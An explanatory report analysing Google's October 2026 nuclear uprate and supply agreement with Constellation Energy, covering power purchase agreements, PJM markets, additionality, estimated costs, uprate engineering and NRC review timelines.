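# Google's 2026 nuclear uprate agreement with Constellation, compared with earlier Big Tech nuclear contracts

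## How data centers buy nuclear power

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers that draw electricity around the clock. Since 2024, the companies that run the largest ones, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, have been signing long contracts for nuclear power. These companies, known as hyperscalers, can pay to upgrade running reactors, buy power that running reactors already produce, pay to restart closed reactors, or back new small ones. The options differ in how soon they deliver power, what it costs, and whether they add to the grid's supply.

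In October 2026, Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts (MW) of extra output from upgrades to reactors that Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear operator in the US, already runs. These upgrades, called uprates, let an existing reactor deliver more electricity by raising its licensed heat output, its efficiency, or both. Meta bought the output of a running plant, Constellation's Clinton station in Illinois, and Microsoft is paying for the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Google is also working with the developer Kairos Power on new reactors in Tennessee, according to its announcement of the Constellation deal (Corio, 2026). Kairos is one of the companies developing small modular reactors (SMRs), which are new designs, usually of 300 MW or less per unit, that developers plan to build largely from factory-made parts.

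The routes differ in how much of the plant exists when the parties sign. Clinton already generates the electricity being sold. An uprate adds capacity to a working reactor that already has a license and a power line. A closed reactor still has its concrete and much of its steel, but it needs repairs, staff and the regulator's permission to run. An SMR is still a design at signing and has yet to be built.

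### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Announcements of these deals nearly always give a figure in megawatts (MW), a measure of power, which is the rate at which a plant can produce electricity. Customers use energy, which is power multiplied by time and is measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). For example, a 1 MW generator produces 1 MWh in an hour at full output and 0.5 MWh at half output (US Energy Information Administration, *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*).

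To get from one to the other over a year, you need the capacity factor: a plant's actual output over a period divided by what it would produce at full power throughout. A year has 8,760 hours, so for a 1,000 MW reactor with a capacity factor of 93%:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.93 = 8,146,800 MWh

or about 8.1 million MWh. That would be a slightly better year than usual. The US nuclear average for 2025 was 91%, according to the EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry*, higher than for any other type of power plant. At 91%, Google's 890 MW would come to about 7.1 million MWh a year.

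Reactors have such high capacity factors because their costs are mostly fixed. Turning one down saves little money, so owners run them at or near full power and stop mainly to refuel, every 18 to 24 months. Most of these stops fall in spring and autumn, when demand is lower, according to the EIA's *How much electricity does a power plant generate?* Warm cooling water cuts a plant's output, so the same reactor has a slightly lower capacity in summer than in winter. This is one reason published figures for a single plant do not always agree.

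### How much electricity, and why day and night

National electricity use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh. The world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The same analysis projects that consumption will reach 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's newer World Energy Outlook puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh, as Kitson (2026) reported in November in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Going from 485 to 950 TWh would take the full output of some 57 reactors like the one in the example above, but the IEA expects most of the increase to come from other sources. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that nuclear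 generation for data centers will rise from around 75 TWh to nearly 120 TWh by 2030, while renewables reach 360 TWh and natural gas around 340 TWh.

Data centers buy nuclear power partly because they cannot easily shut down at night, when solar panels produce nothing. Operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. The equipment is also too expensive to leave idle overnight just to save on electricity. The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data center, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant of the same power.

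A reactor can't meet this need by itself. A plant with a capacity factor of 91% loses the equivalent of about 33 days of full output a year, and refueling takes a whole unit offline for weeks. A data center that buys nuclear power therefore still relies on the grid and its own batteries and backup generators for uninterrupted power. Reactors are attractive because they produce about the same amount of power day and night, in winter and summer, and their owners schedule most interruptions well in advance.

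### What a power purchase agreement fixes

Data center owners usually buy nuclear power through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity, or its financial equivalent, on agreed terms. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a PPA can give the owner certainty on matters including price, volume and carbon intensity.

A nuclear power purchase agreement (PPA) states its volume in megawatts or as a share of the plant's output. In many PPAs the buyer pays for what the plant generates, so when the reactor produces less, the buyer receives less power and pays less. Constellation's executives said the nuclear PPAs the company announced in mid-2026 would run for 15 to 20 years and start between 2029 and 2032, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Google's contract for the restart of Duane Arnold, a closed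 plant in Iowa, runs for 25 years.

Companies rarely publish the prices in these contracts. One of the few available figures is in the law firm Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026), which lists Microsoft as paying about $100 per MWh at Three Mile Island. Microsoft's share there is about 835 MW, so it would pay roughly $670 million a year if the reactor runs at the 2025 average capacity factor.

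The contract clauses that determine who bears the cost of delay are usually confidential. Under a PPA, the buyer generally starts paying when deliveries begin, so an owner whose project slips by a year goes without that year's revenue while interest on its loans accumulates. Contracts often also include damages for lateness and a final date after which the buyer may withdraw. These terms don't fully protect the buyer, which must still find electricity for its servers elsewhere at market prices. Delay is hardly a concern with a plant that is already running, but it matters a great deal with SMRs, since the IEA does not expect the first commercial ones to start up until around 2030.

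PPAs can be physical or virtual. Under a physical PPA, Pillsbury explains, the buyer takes title to the electricity and the grid delivers it. Under a virtual PPA, the buyer keeps buying power from its local utility, the generator sells into the wholesale market, and the two settle the difference between the market price and a fixed price. If the fixed price is $80 per MWh and the market price is $100, the generator pays the buyer $20 per MWh. If the market price falls to $50, the buyer pays the generator $30. The generator ends up with $80 either way. The buyer also pays a nearly fixed price, provided that its utility bill moves with the same market.

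Even under a physical PPA, a data center draws its electricity from a grid shared by many generators, not from a particular plant. If a reactor in Illinois generates a megawatt-hour while a data center in Virginia uses one, the contract matches the two in the accounts but does not determine where the electricity flows. The main exception is co-location, where the data center sits beside the power plant and gets some or all of its electricity directly, without using the public grid.

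A data center can contract for as much clean power as it uses in a year and still run on gas or coal on a windless night. To close this gap, Google and Microsoft have set targets to match their consumption with low-emissions generation in every hour by 2030. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can cover up to 80% of hours at a broadly competitive cost, but that getting close to 100% usually costs more. Reactors are most useful to these companies in the remaining hours, which gives them another reason to pay for supply that runs at night.

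For the plant's owner, the main benefit of a PPA is that it makes borrowing easier. Wholesale power prices vary from year to year, so a lender who must wait 20 years for repayment will charge more interest or refuse the loan. A contract with a very rich customer removes much of that risk. As a hypothetical but plausible example, repaying $1 billion over 20 years costs about $110 million a year at 9% interest and about $87 million at 6%. Corio writes that Google, as anchor customer, provides the "long-term revenue certainty" that the Constellation upgrades need. Google has an interest in describing its role this way, but borrowing against a long-term contract is ordinary project finance.

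### PJM, its two markets and its queue

All the reactors in Google's October agreement feed the grid operated by PJM, the largest grid operator and power market in the US. PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It balances supply and demand from moment to moment, plans the high-voltage network, and runs the markets in which plant owners earn revenue. It owns no power plants itself.

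A plant there can earn money in two main ways. The first is the energy market, which pays for the megawatt-hours the plant produces. Owners offer their output at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. The offer from the last plant it needs sets the price, though prices differ between places where the lines are congested. Reactor owners offer low prices, and their plants nearly always run.

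The capacity market pays plants for being available in a future year, separately from any energy they sell. PJM estimates how much capacity it will need when supply is tightest that year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction in advance. The winners receive a daily payment for each megawatt and face penalties if they fail to perform in an emergency. At an illustrative auction price of $200 per MW per day, a 1,000 MW reactor credited for its full capacity would earn $73 million a year from the capacity market. The same reactor would earn about $405 million from selling 8.1 million MWh of energy at $50 per MWh.

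Whether a contract adds new capacity also affects other customers through the capacity market. A new data center raises the amount of capacity that PJM must buy. Supply rises too if the hyperscaler brings new megawatts, but if it contracts for existing ones, supply stays the same and other customers may pay more.

New power plants and large data centers have to wait in a queue to connect to the grid. The grid operator or local utility first studies whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra flow, what would need reinforcing, and how to divide the cost. Applicants then wait for the construction. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions, compared with one to two years to build a data center. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects are stalled in such queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to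 2030*. One GW is 1,000 MW. A plant that already has its power lines has a considerable advantage, although increasing its output may also require a study.

### New capacity and additionality

People who argue about these contracts often confuse new capacity with additionality. New capacity means megawatts that the grid did not have before the project, as opposed to existing output under a new contract. Anyone can count it once the work is complete. Additionality means that the buyer's contract caused capacity to be built or kept when it otherwise would not have been. Judging that requires guessing what would have happened without the contract.

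A contract's additionality can differ greatly from the new capacity it brings, as at the Clinton plant in Illinois. Meta's contract there covers 1,121 MW for 20 years from June 2027, but the only new capacity is the 30 MW that Constellation says it will add through uprates. KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy* reported that the plant was in danger of closing when a state subsidy ran out in 2027. If it would have closed, Meta's contract preserved more than 1,000 MW, and the additionality is large. If another buyer or a new subsidy would have kept it open, the contract mostly changed who could claim electricity that Illinois was going to have anyway. Another buyer seems plausible, since demand was climbing by 2025.

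Uprates clearly add new capacity once the work is complete, but it is harder to show that they depended on a tech company's money. Plant owners were carrying out uprates long before any hyperscaler offered to pay for them, and high power prices might have persuaded Constellation to do some of this work alone. The case for additionality is perhaps strongest for SMRs, since few utilities would order an untried design without a committed customer, but none of the 45 GW of SMR capacity that the IEA counts as planned for data centers is running yet. Corio writes that Google has "enabled" over 1.5 GW of new nuclear capacity in the US through uprates and restarts. Outsiders will be able to check that figure when the projects are finished, but whether Google enabled the capacity depends on what Constellation and the other owners would have done without Google's money.

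## Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation

Google and Constellation announced two contracts on 6 October 2026. Under the first, a 20-year power purchase agreement, Google will buy 890 MW of capacity that Constellation plans to add by upgrading 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Under the second, Google will buy another 2,700 MW for 15 years, and this power can come from plants already operating. About a quarter of the 3,590 MW total is new, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026).

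The upgrades will cost more than $4.3 billion, and accounts differ on who is funding them. The Chicago business paper Crain's, quoted by Miller (2026) in *Roundup*, says Google is "bankrolling" the work. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) describes the sum as new investment by Constellation. The second account better fits a PPA, in which Constellation raises and spends the money and Google repays it over 20 years by buying the electricity.

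### Which plants, and when

Local coverage gives most of the split between plants. Crain's reports that four Illinois plants (Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle and Quad Cities) will add 450 MW for $2 billion. *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal* (Knapp, 2026) reports an estimated gain of 97 MW at the Salem plant in New Jersey. That leaves 343 MW for Pennsylvania, and since the agreement covers six plants, only one can be there. It is very likely Limerick, near Philadelphia, because Constellation said in 2025 that it was looking for customers to support a 340 MW increase at that plant.

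| Plant | State | Added capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle, Quad Cities | Illinois | 450 MW | Crain's, quoted by Miller |
| Salem | New Jersey | 97 MW | Knapp |
| Probably Limerick | Pennsylvania | 343 MW | Remainder |

These six plants have two reactors each, or 12 in total, but the contract covers 11. It is unclear which reactor Constellation is leaving out.

Salem is harder to count because Constellation owns only 43% of it, and the energy company PSEG owns the rest. If 97 MW is the gain for the whole plant, Constellation's share is about 42 MW. If 97 MW is already Constellation's share, the whole plant will gain about 226 MW, and PSEG will have about 129 MW to sell. The second reading fits the contract better. Adding 450, 97 and Limerick's 340 gives 887 MW, almost exactly the contract volume, while counting only 42 MW for Salem leaves the total nearly 60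 MW short. This is weak evidence, since the Limerick plan may have grown since 2025, and PSEG might also have agreed to let Constellation sell the whole gain.

The companies expect the first uprate by 2028 and the last before the end of 2032. They have not said how much capacity will arrive each year, but Google has indicated roughly how much its agreements should supply by the end of the decade. The US Department of Energy wants 5 GW of extra nuclear capacity from uprates and restarts by 2030, and Corio writes that Google's agreements should supply nearly 25% of that, or slightly less than 1,250 MW.

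Google's US uprates and restarts total about 1,600 MW: 890 MW from Constellation, 615 MW from the Duane Arnold restart (as listed by Pillsbury), and around 96 MW from uprates at two plants in Georgia. About 350 MW of this total seems to be due after 2030. If Duane Arnold and the Georgia uprates are finished by then, all 350 MW must come from Constellation, or about 40% of its 890 MW. If the Georgia uprates also come after 2030, Constellation's share of the late capacity falls to about 255 MW, or 29% of its 890 MW. Both figures are inferred from rounded numbers, and neither company has published a split.

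The later projects will have little room for delay. When Constellation announced new turbines for Byron and Braidwood in 2023, it planned to install them in stages during refueling outages, which come every 18 to 24 months. If it does the same for Google, each reactor has only three or four suitable outages left before the end of 2032. If a project misses one, Constellation must wait for the next or schedule an extra shutdown, losing the whole unit's revenue during that time for a fairly small increase in output.

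### The 2,700 MW from existing plants

The larger contract is for energy supply and is not tied to a specific power source, BNN Bloomberg reports. Constellation has a large fleet of gas plants as well as its reactors, and the published terms do not require it to supply the 2,700 MW from reactors.

This contract could supply more than three times as much energy as the uprate PPA. If Google takes the full 2,700 MW around the clock, it will use about 23.7 million MWh a year. The upgrades should yield about 7.25 million MWh a year, assuming a capacity factor of 93%. Constellation's fleet, excluding Salem, achieved that factor in the second quarter of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society.

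Constellation says the 15-year contract will keep existing plants economically viable. The plants will continue to supply the public grid, unlike in a co-location deal. But Google's data centers will also draw on that grid, and this contract adds no supply to match their demand, which matters for other customers' bills in PJM.

The claim about viability would have been stronger a few years ago. Illinois passed a law in 2016 that subsidized nuclear plants and helped keep Clinton from closing, and a second law in 2021 added more support, according to the Miami Herald. The market has since improved. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed contracts for roughly 890 MW of output from existing plants, coincidentally the same size as the Google uprates. On that quarter's earnings call, its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, called existing generation the "bedrock" of the early data economy.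 A company with this many customers seems unlikely to close reactors. The 2,700 MW contract therefore probably has low additionality, though 15 years of predictable income might make it easier to justify expensive maintenance or license renewals.

### Further projects, AI tools and the November results

The companies also agreed on a framework for considering further projects, starting in the PJM region. These could include new clean generation, storage, and demand response, in which customers cut their electricity use when supply is tight. World Nuclear News describes the framework as a way to "evaluate opportunities", so neither side is committed to building anything under it.

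Constellation will also pay Google for Google Cloud and its Gemini Enterprise AI product under a five-year technology agreement. According to Corio, Constellation will use AI agents to plan uprates faster, streamline construction and optimize the plants' output. If the agents help Constellation prepare an uprate in time for an earlier refueling outage, the saving could be considerable. No results are available yet, and the claims come from Google, which sells the product.

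Constellation returned to the idea of combining old and new capacity in its November report of third-quarter results. It is now pursuing hybrid contracts, which add batteries, other generation or demand response to the output of existing plants. Dominguez called this "a new way to pair the existing fleet with incremental capacity" (quoted in Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). The offer suggests customers want new megawatts faster, or in larger amounts, than uprates alone can supply.

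Constellation's results that quarter were well above expectations, and it raised its targets for the year, according to BFM Bourse's *Constellation Energy rassure sur les datacenters et relève ses prévisions*. Sales of the uprated output to Google cannot have contributed to either, since deliveries do not begin until 2028.

### What the upgrades cost

Spending $4.3 billion on 890 MW works out to an average of about $4,800 per kilowatt (kW). The Illinois projects look cheaper, at about $4,400 per kW, compared with about $5,200 for the rest. If Constellation is paying for only 42 MW at Salem, the $4.3 billion covers about 835 MW, and the average rises to around $5,150 per kW.

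Neither company has disclosed the price Google will pay per MWh. It is possible, however, to estimate how much Constellation would need just to recover its investment. The method is the same as for a mortgage. If *C* is the capital cost and *r* the annual rate of return, equal payments over 20 years come to:

annual payment = *C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−20)

With *C* at $4.3 billion and *r* at 8%, the payment is about $438 million a year. Dividing this by the annual output of 7.25 million MWh gives about $60 per MWh. This is an illustration, and the 8% is an assumption. The result moves by $4 to $5 for each percentage point:

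| Rate of return | Annual payment | Capital cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $375 million | $52 |
| 8% | $438 million | $60 |
| 10% | $505 million | $70 |
| 12% | $576 million | $79 |

These figures leave out fuel, operating costs and the interest that builds up before the first delivery, which would raise the price Constellation needs, and tax credits, which would lower it. If the upgraded equipment earned money for 30 years, spreading the cost over that period would lower the figure at 8% to about $53.

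If Google were paying about $100 per MWh, as Microsoft is for the Three Mile Island restart, Constellation would have about $40 per MWh left for fuel, operation and profit after recovering its capital at 8%. The actual price may be higher or lower, and the companies have not said whether it includes payment for capacity, which Constellation could otherwise sell in PJM's auctions.

Google could afford even a high price. The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kW. At that rate, 890 MW of data centers would cost $36 billion to $45 billion, about eight to ten times as much as the upgrades. A company spending that much has good reason to care more about when the electricity arrives than about a few dollars per MWh.

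The companies have also not disclosed the terms on delay and cost overruns. If the price is fixed, Constellation bears the overruns. A 20% overrun would raise the capital cost by about $12 per MWh at the 8% rate, enough to use up much of a normal profit margin. If the price rises with construction costs, Google bears some of this risk. Corio said that other grid customers will pay none of the costs, but that does not establish how the two companies divide them.

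The average upgrade in this program adds 81 MW and costs about $390 million. If Constellation had already spent most of that and then missed a refueling outage, waiting 18 to 24 months for the next one would cost it roughly $47 million to $63 million at 8% a year. It might also owe Google damages, depending on the contract.

### Would Constellation have upgraded the reactors anyway?

Constellation was planning uprates on this scale well before Google signed. Bloomberg's *Top US Nuke Plant Owner Wants to Add Equivalent of One Reactor* reported in May 2024 that Dominguez expected to add about 1,000 MW across its 14 nuclear plants. Constellation was already spending $800 million on work at Byron and Braidwood that it had announced in 2023 without a hyperscaler as a customer. It said a federal tax credit for new carbon-free electricity helped make that investment economic.

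On the other hand, owners can drop planned uprates when power prices disappoint. The 2023 announcement also says that uprates had been "cancelled a decade ago due to market forces". In 2025, before any deal with Google, Limerick's owner said publicly that it was seeking customer commitments for a 340 MW uprate there. If Limerick is the Pennsylvania plant in the Google deal, that uprate makes up more than a third of the 890 MW, and the statement is decent evidence of additionality, although a seller has an obvious reason to say it needs customers.

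It seems the decision could have gone either way. If Constellation sold the extra output on the open market, at $50 per MWh for energy and $200 per MW per day for capacity, it would receive about $59 per MWh. At an 8% return, the capital alone costs $60 per MWh, so the project would fall short even before paying for fuel. At 6%, it would have $7 per MWh to spare. Higher market prices or a tax credit could make the upgrades profitable without Google, but a lender might charge more without Google's contract. On these figures, the companies' claim that the PPA provides the revenue certainty the investment needs is plausible, though it is hard to test from outside.

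Some of the 890 MW may come from work that was already under way. The Google deal includes Byron and Braidwood, and the published terms do not establish whether the 890 MW includes the turbines announced for those plants in 2023. Constellation first expected the $800 million turbine project to add about 135 MW, and a later factsheet from Constellation (2025) gives 158 MW for the same investment.

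The evidence is mixed on whether the Google agreement includes the extra output from the turbines. Constellation expected the first of that output as early as 2026, two years before the first delivery to Google, and it describes the $4.3 billion as new investment. This suggests that the turbines are separate. But Constellation did not expect their full output until 2029, so the two schedules overlap. The factsheet also counts the turbines' 158 MW toward a total of up to one gigawatt over the next decade. Constellation's contracts with Google, Amazon, Meta and Walmart already involve about 1,140 MW of uprates. Adding the turbines would bring the total to about 1,300 MW, well above the plan. The total would be closer to the plan if the contracts already included the turbines, but Constellation may have found more projects as demand grew.

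If the 890 MW includes all the 2023 work, Google's contract can have caused at most about 730 MW of it. The contract could still have sped up the rest, since the 2025 factsheet gave a timeframe of "the next decade" and Constellation now promises to finish by the end of 2032.

Google was also not the only possible customer. Amazon signed its own 20-year contract with Constellation less than a week earlier, and the two deals together support almost 1.1 GW of expansions (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). If Google had not signed, Amazon or another hyperscaler might well have taken its place. It therefore seems likely that long contracts from technology companies caused a good part of this capacity to go ahead, or to go ahead earlier, but less likely that it depended on Google in particular.

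### Are uprates a substitute for new reactors?

Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* objects that the US also needs to build and restart reactors if it wants a real nuclear revival. The limited potential of uprates supports this. Companies and analysts estimate that uprates could eventually add 6,000 to 8,000 MW nationwide, according to New York Times coverage quoted by Miller. Google's deal would account for 11% to 15% of that. At a 93% capacity factor, 8,000 MW would produce about 65 million MWh a year, while the world's data centers used 485 million MWh in 2025. Once owners have upgraded the suitable reactors, any further growth has to come from restarts, new reactors or other kinds of power plant.

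Corio, Google's head of energy and power, defended uprating to the New York Times as "the fastest way" to add clean capacity with confidence. The plants and their grid connections already exist. Google is also investing in new reactors, which answers the charge that it is neglecting them but does not raise the limit on how much capacity uprates can add. The danger is that hyperscalers could put off ordering new designs because uprates are easier to buy, and a reactor not ordered until the 2030s will not be ready when the uprates run out.

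Jennifer Walling, chief executive of the Illinois Environmental Council, told the Chicago Tribune that she was concerned about Google supporting nuclear power and gas instead of wind and solar. Google agreed in 2025 to buy most of the output of a gas plant under construction in Decatur, Illinois. Walling's group generally opposes nuclear power, but it has backed legislation that included both nuclear power and renewables when the renewable investment was larger. Her comparison, then, is with the wind and solar farms that $4.3 billion might have built. Those farms could produce cheap energy, but they would have to wait for a grid connection, and Google would still need other supply or a great deal of storage at night.

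## How an uprate gets more power from a reactor

The speed and cost of an uprate depend mostly on how much of the plant the owner has to change. In a nuclear plant, fission in the fuel heats water, the heat makes steam, and the steam spins a turbine that drives a generator. Only about a third of the heat becomes electricity. The rest leaves through the cooling water or a cooling tower. So:

electrical output = heat output × efficiency

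An owner can raise the reactor's heat output, the plant's efficiency, or both. Raising the heat output requires permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each reactor's NRC license sets a maximum heat output for the core, and many of the plant's safety analyses depend on that limit, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*. Raising the efficiency doesn't change the heat output, so the owner doesn't need a higher limit.

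Consider a reactor that produces 3,500 MW of heat at an efficiency of 33.5%, which is typical of a large US unit:

| Change | Heat output | Efficiency | Electrical output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 MW | 33.5% | 1,172.5 MW | |
| 1.6% more heat | 3,556 MW | 33.5% | 1,191.3 MW | 19 MW |
| One point of efficiency | 3,500 MW | 34.5% | 1,207.5 MW | 35 MW |
| 7% more heat | 3,745 MW | 33.5% | 1,254.6 MW | 82 MW |
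| 15% more heat | 4,025 MW | 33.5% | 1,348.4 MW | 176 MW |

Producing more heat also produces more waste heat. The 15% increase adds 525 MW of heat, of which 349 MW ends up in the river or the air. This can be a problem where a permit limits the temperature of the discharged water. Raising efficiency by one percentage point instead cuts waste heat by 35 MW and sends that power to the grid.

Most of the efficiency gains come from the turbines. Modern blades are longer and have more complex shapes, so they extract more work from the same steam. Owners can also replace the equipment that dries and reheats steam between turbine stages, the heaters that warm water before it is boiled again, and the condenser tubes. Together these changes can add more than 50 MW per reactor, according to *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study by the engineering firm Sargent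 & Lundy for Idaho National Laboratory. Many plants have already made some of these changes, so they have less to gain.

### The NRC's three classes

The NRC sorts increases in heat output by size. The smallest type, measurement uncertainty recapture, adds less than 2%. Operators can't measure a reactor's heat output directly, so they calculate it, mainly from the flow of feedwater, the water pumped in to make steam. To allow for instrument error, NRC rules traditionally required accident analyses to assume that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power. Ultrasonic flow meters, which POWER Magazine describes as the basis of these uprates, are much more accurate. If a new meter cuts the possible error to 0.4%, the owner can raise the reactor's power by 1.6% and still stay within the 102% that the analyses already cover.

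Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois seems to be getting an uprate of this size. In June 2026 the company disclosed plans to add 30 MW there as part of a contract with Walmart. That is about 1.6% of the plant's capacity, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden* (2026). Constellation said it had already been planning this uprate, so the contract may not have caused it.

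Stretch uprates use spare capacity in the original design to raise a reactor's power by up to about 7%. The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* describes them as changes to instrument settings without major changes to the plant, but Fidlow finds that owners often have to make significant modifications.

Extended uprates add more power, up to about 20%. At refueling, the owner loads a larger share of fresh fuel, or fuel with slightly more fissile uranium-235, and rearranges the core so that it produces more heat on average. More water and steam must then flow through the rest of the plant, so the owner typically has to modify or replace the high-pressure turbine, the pumps that return condensed steam, the generator, and the large transformer that raises the voltage for the grid. A large uprate can involve ten major modifications.

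Fidlow gives typical durations and costs, measured from the start of the project:

| Class | Extra heat | Duration | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | 2–3 years | About $1,400 |
| Stretch | Up to about 7% | 5–7 years | Over $3,000 |
| Extended | Up to about 20% | Similar to stretch | Similar to stretch |

Recent projects seem to cost more than this. C2ES (2025), a US climate and energy think tank, found costs of $4,200 to $7,400 per kW in project data and studies from the previous ten years. The $4,800 average for Google's agreement with Constellation is toward the lower end of that range.

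The agreement adds about 81 MW per reactor on average, almost exactly what a 7% stretch uprate would give the example reactor, but the gains vary widely. If the 343 MW in Pennsylvania is all at Limerick's two reactors, each gains about 172 MW, which is clearly an extended uprate. The 450 MW in Illinois is only 56 to 64 MW per reactor, depending on whether the one reactor missing from the deal is in Illinois. Constellation could get that much from better flow meters and more efficient turbines, without a large increase in heat.

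Salem in New Jersey falls in between. PSEG, the plant's majority owner, has told the NRC to expect applications for stretch uprates at both reactors. *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals* (Howland, 2026) reports that the owners plan to add 200 MW in total. Constellation owns 43% of the plant, so its share would be 86 MW. The 97 MW reported for Salem in the Google deal is therefore probably Constellation's share, not the whole plant's gain. At 100 MW per reactor, the project probably also includes some efficiency work.

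### Reactor design and safety margins

The US has two kinds of commercial reactor, and they have different limits. In a boiling water reactor, such as those at LaSalle, Quad Cities and Limerick, water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurized water reactor, such as those at Byron, Braidwood and Salem, the water in the core stays liquid under high pressure and passes its heat to a second loop of water through large heat exchangers called steam generators.

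Owners of pressurized water reactors usually keep uprates small enough to avoid replacing the steam generators, which is expensive. Boiling water reactors don't have steam generators, and their owners have also had generic guidance for uprates of up to 20% since 1995. Fidlow calculates that boiling water reactors now run at 114% of their original licensed heat output on average, compared with about 105% for pressurized water reactors.

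Crain's, quoted by Miller, lists steam generators among the equipment that Constellation will modernize in Illinois for Google. If this means replacing them, the work at Byron or Braidwood would be unusually extensive for the megawatts gained. "Steam generators" may just be a loose term for the turbines and generators.

Before approving any increase in a reactor's heat output, the NRC needs evidence that the plant could still survive an accident. The main difficulty is that nuclear fuel continues to produce heat after the reactor shuts down, initially about 6% to 7% of full power. A reactor that was running at 15% higher power has about 15% more of this decay heat to remove, often with the same emergency pumps and containment building. Engineers therefore recalculate how hot the fuel would get if a large pipe broke, how high the pressure in the containment would rise, and whether the cooling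 water could absorb the extra heat. They also check what would happen if the control rods failed to stop the reaction.

A recapture uprate needs relatively little of this work, since existing analyses cover the higher power. An extended uprate needs nearly all of it. Plants with small or weak containments may run out of margin well before a 20% increase. Higher flows also wear out pipes and other equipment faster, so the owner has to inspect them more often.

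### Byron and Braidwood

The $800 million turbine project that Constellation (2023) announced for Byron and Braidwood is an example of raising efficiency. A later estimate put the added output at 158 MW, or about 40 MW for each of the four reactors. In the example above, adding 40 MW would take an efficiency gain of slightly more than one percentage point.

The cost works out to about $5,900 per kW at the original estimate of 135 MW and $5,100 at 158 MW. Both figures are higher than the average for the Google deal, even though Constellation doesn't have to increase the reactors' heat output. But some of the money probably pays for maintenance. Turbines typically have a design life of 40 years, according to Fidlow, and the four reactors entered service between 1985 and 1988. If most of the old equipment is original, Constellation would have needed to replace or refurbish much of it soon anyway.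 The extra megawatts would then cost $800 million minus the cost of that work, which Constellation has not published.

Constellation began work at Byron in March 2026 and expects to finish around 2028, according to Hoodline's *Byron and Braidwood Boost Power Capacity for Illinois Data Center Growth* (2026), citing the Chicago Tribune. Work at Braidwood is due to run from spring 2027 to around 2029. The schedule hasn't changed since Constellation gave it in 2023, but most of the installation is still to be done.

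The plants' licenses may matter more to Google than the turbine schedule. Byron's reactors are licensed until 2044 and 2046, and Braidwood's until 2046 and 2047, according to World Nuclear News' 2023 article *Reprieved Illinois plants to be uprated*. Google's 20-year purchases start between 2028 and 2032, so they end between 2048 and 2052. Unless Constellation extends the licenses, the plants would have to close before the contract ends. The NRC has already granted Dresden such an extension, and Constellation has said it hopes to run its reactors for 80 years, so the risk is probably manageable.

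### How long the review takes

To increase a reactor's heat output, the owner applies to the NRC for a license amendment. The public has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing, while NRC engineers check the owner's calculations. For extended uprates, the staff typically publishes a draft environmental assessment. The staff can authorize an uprate while a hearing is under way.

The NRC aims to complete its review within 12 months for an extended uprate, nine months for a stretch uprate and six months for a recapture. Past reviews have sometimes taken much longer. Sarikaya (2025), in *Analytical and Review Efficiencies for Power Uprate Submittals*, an industry presentation to the NRC, gives the history of two boiling water plants, Nine Mile Point 2 in New York and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania:

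| | Nine Mile Point 2 | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Extended uprate review | 31 months | 23 months |
| Wider operating range review | 22 months | 18 months |
| Recapture review | | 9 months |
| Total review time | 53 months | 50 months |
| Implementation time | 76 months | 62 months |

The wider operating range lets a boiling water reactor stay at high power over a broader range of water flows through the core, so operators move the control rods less often. The owners applied for it separately from the uprate, and Peach Bottom's owner made a third application for the recapture. Sarikaya, an engineer at Constellation, puts this sequence at about six years, so the implementation times presumably include the reviews.

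Sarikaya proposes submitting all three requests together. One set of calculations could cover them all, and the NRC would not have to review three very similar analyses. Sarikaya, whose company wants faster reviews, estimates that a combined review would take 24 months. That would be a large improvement, but still twice the NRC's target for an extended uprate alone.

Fidlow found that the NRC had not approved a stretch or extended uprate since 2017, and that its staff had lost some of the necessary expertise. The agency now expects 32 applications by 2032, for about 2,420 MW of electricity, according to its *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, last updated in March 2026. Half of them are due in 2027. A 2025 version of the list had 30 applications, for about 2,140 MW. Some dates have slipped since then. Wolf Creek in Kansas, for example, moved its application from the third quarter of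 2026 to the second quarter of 2027.

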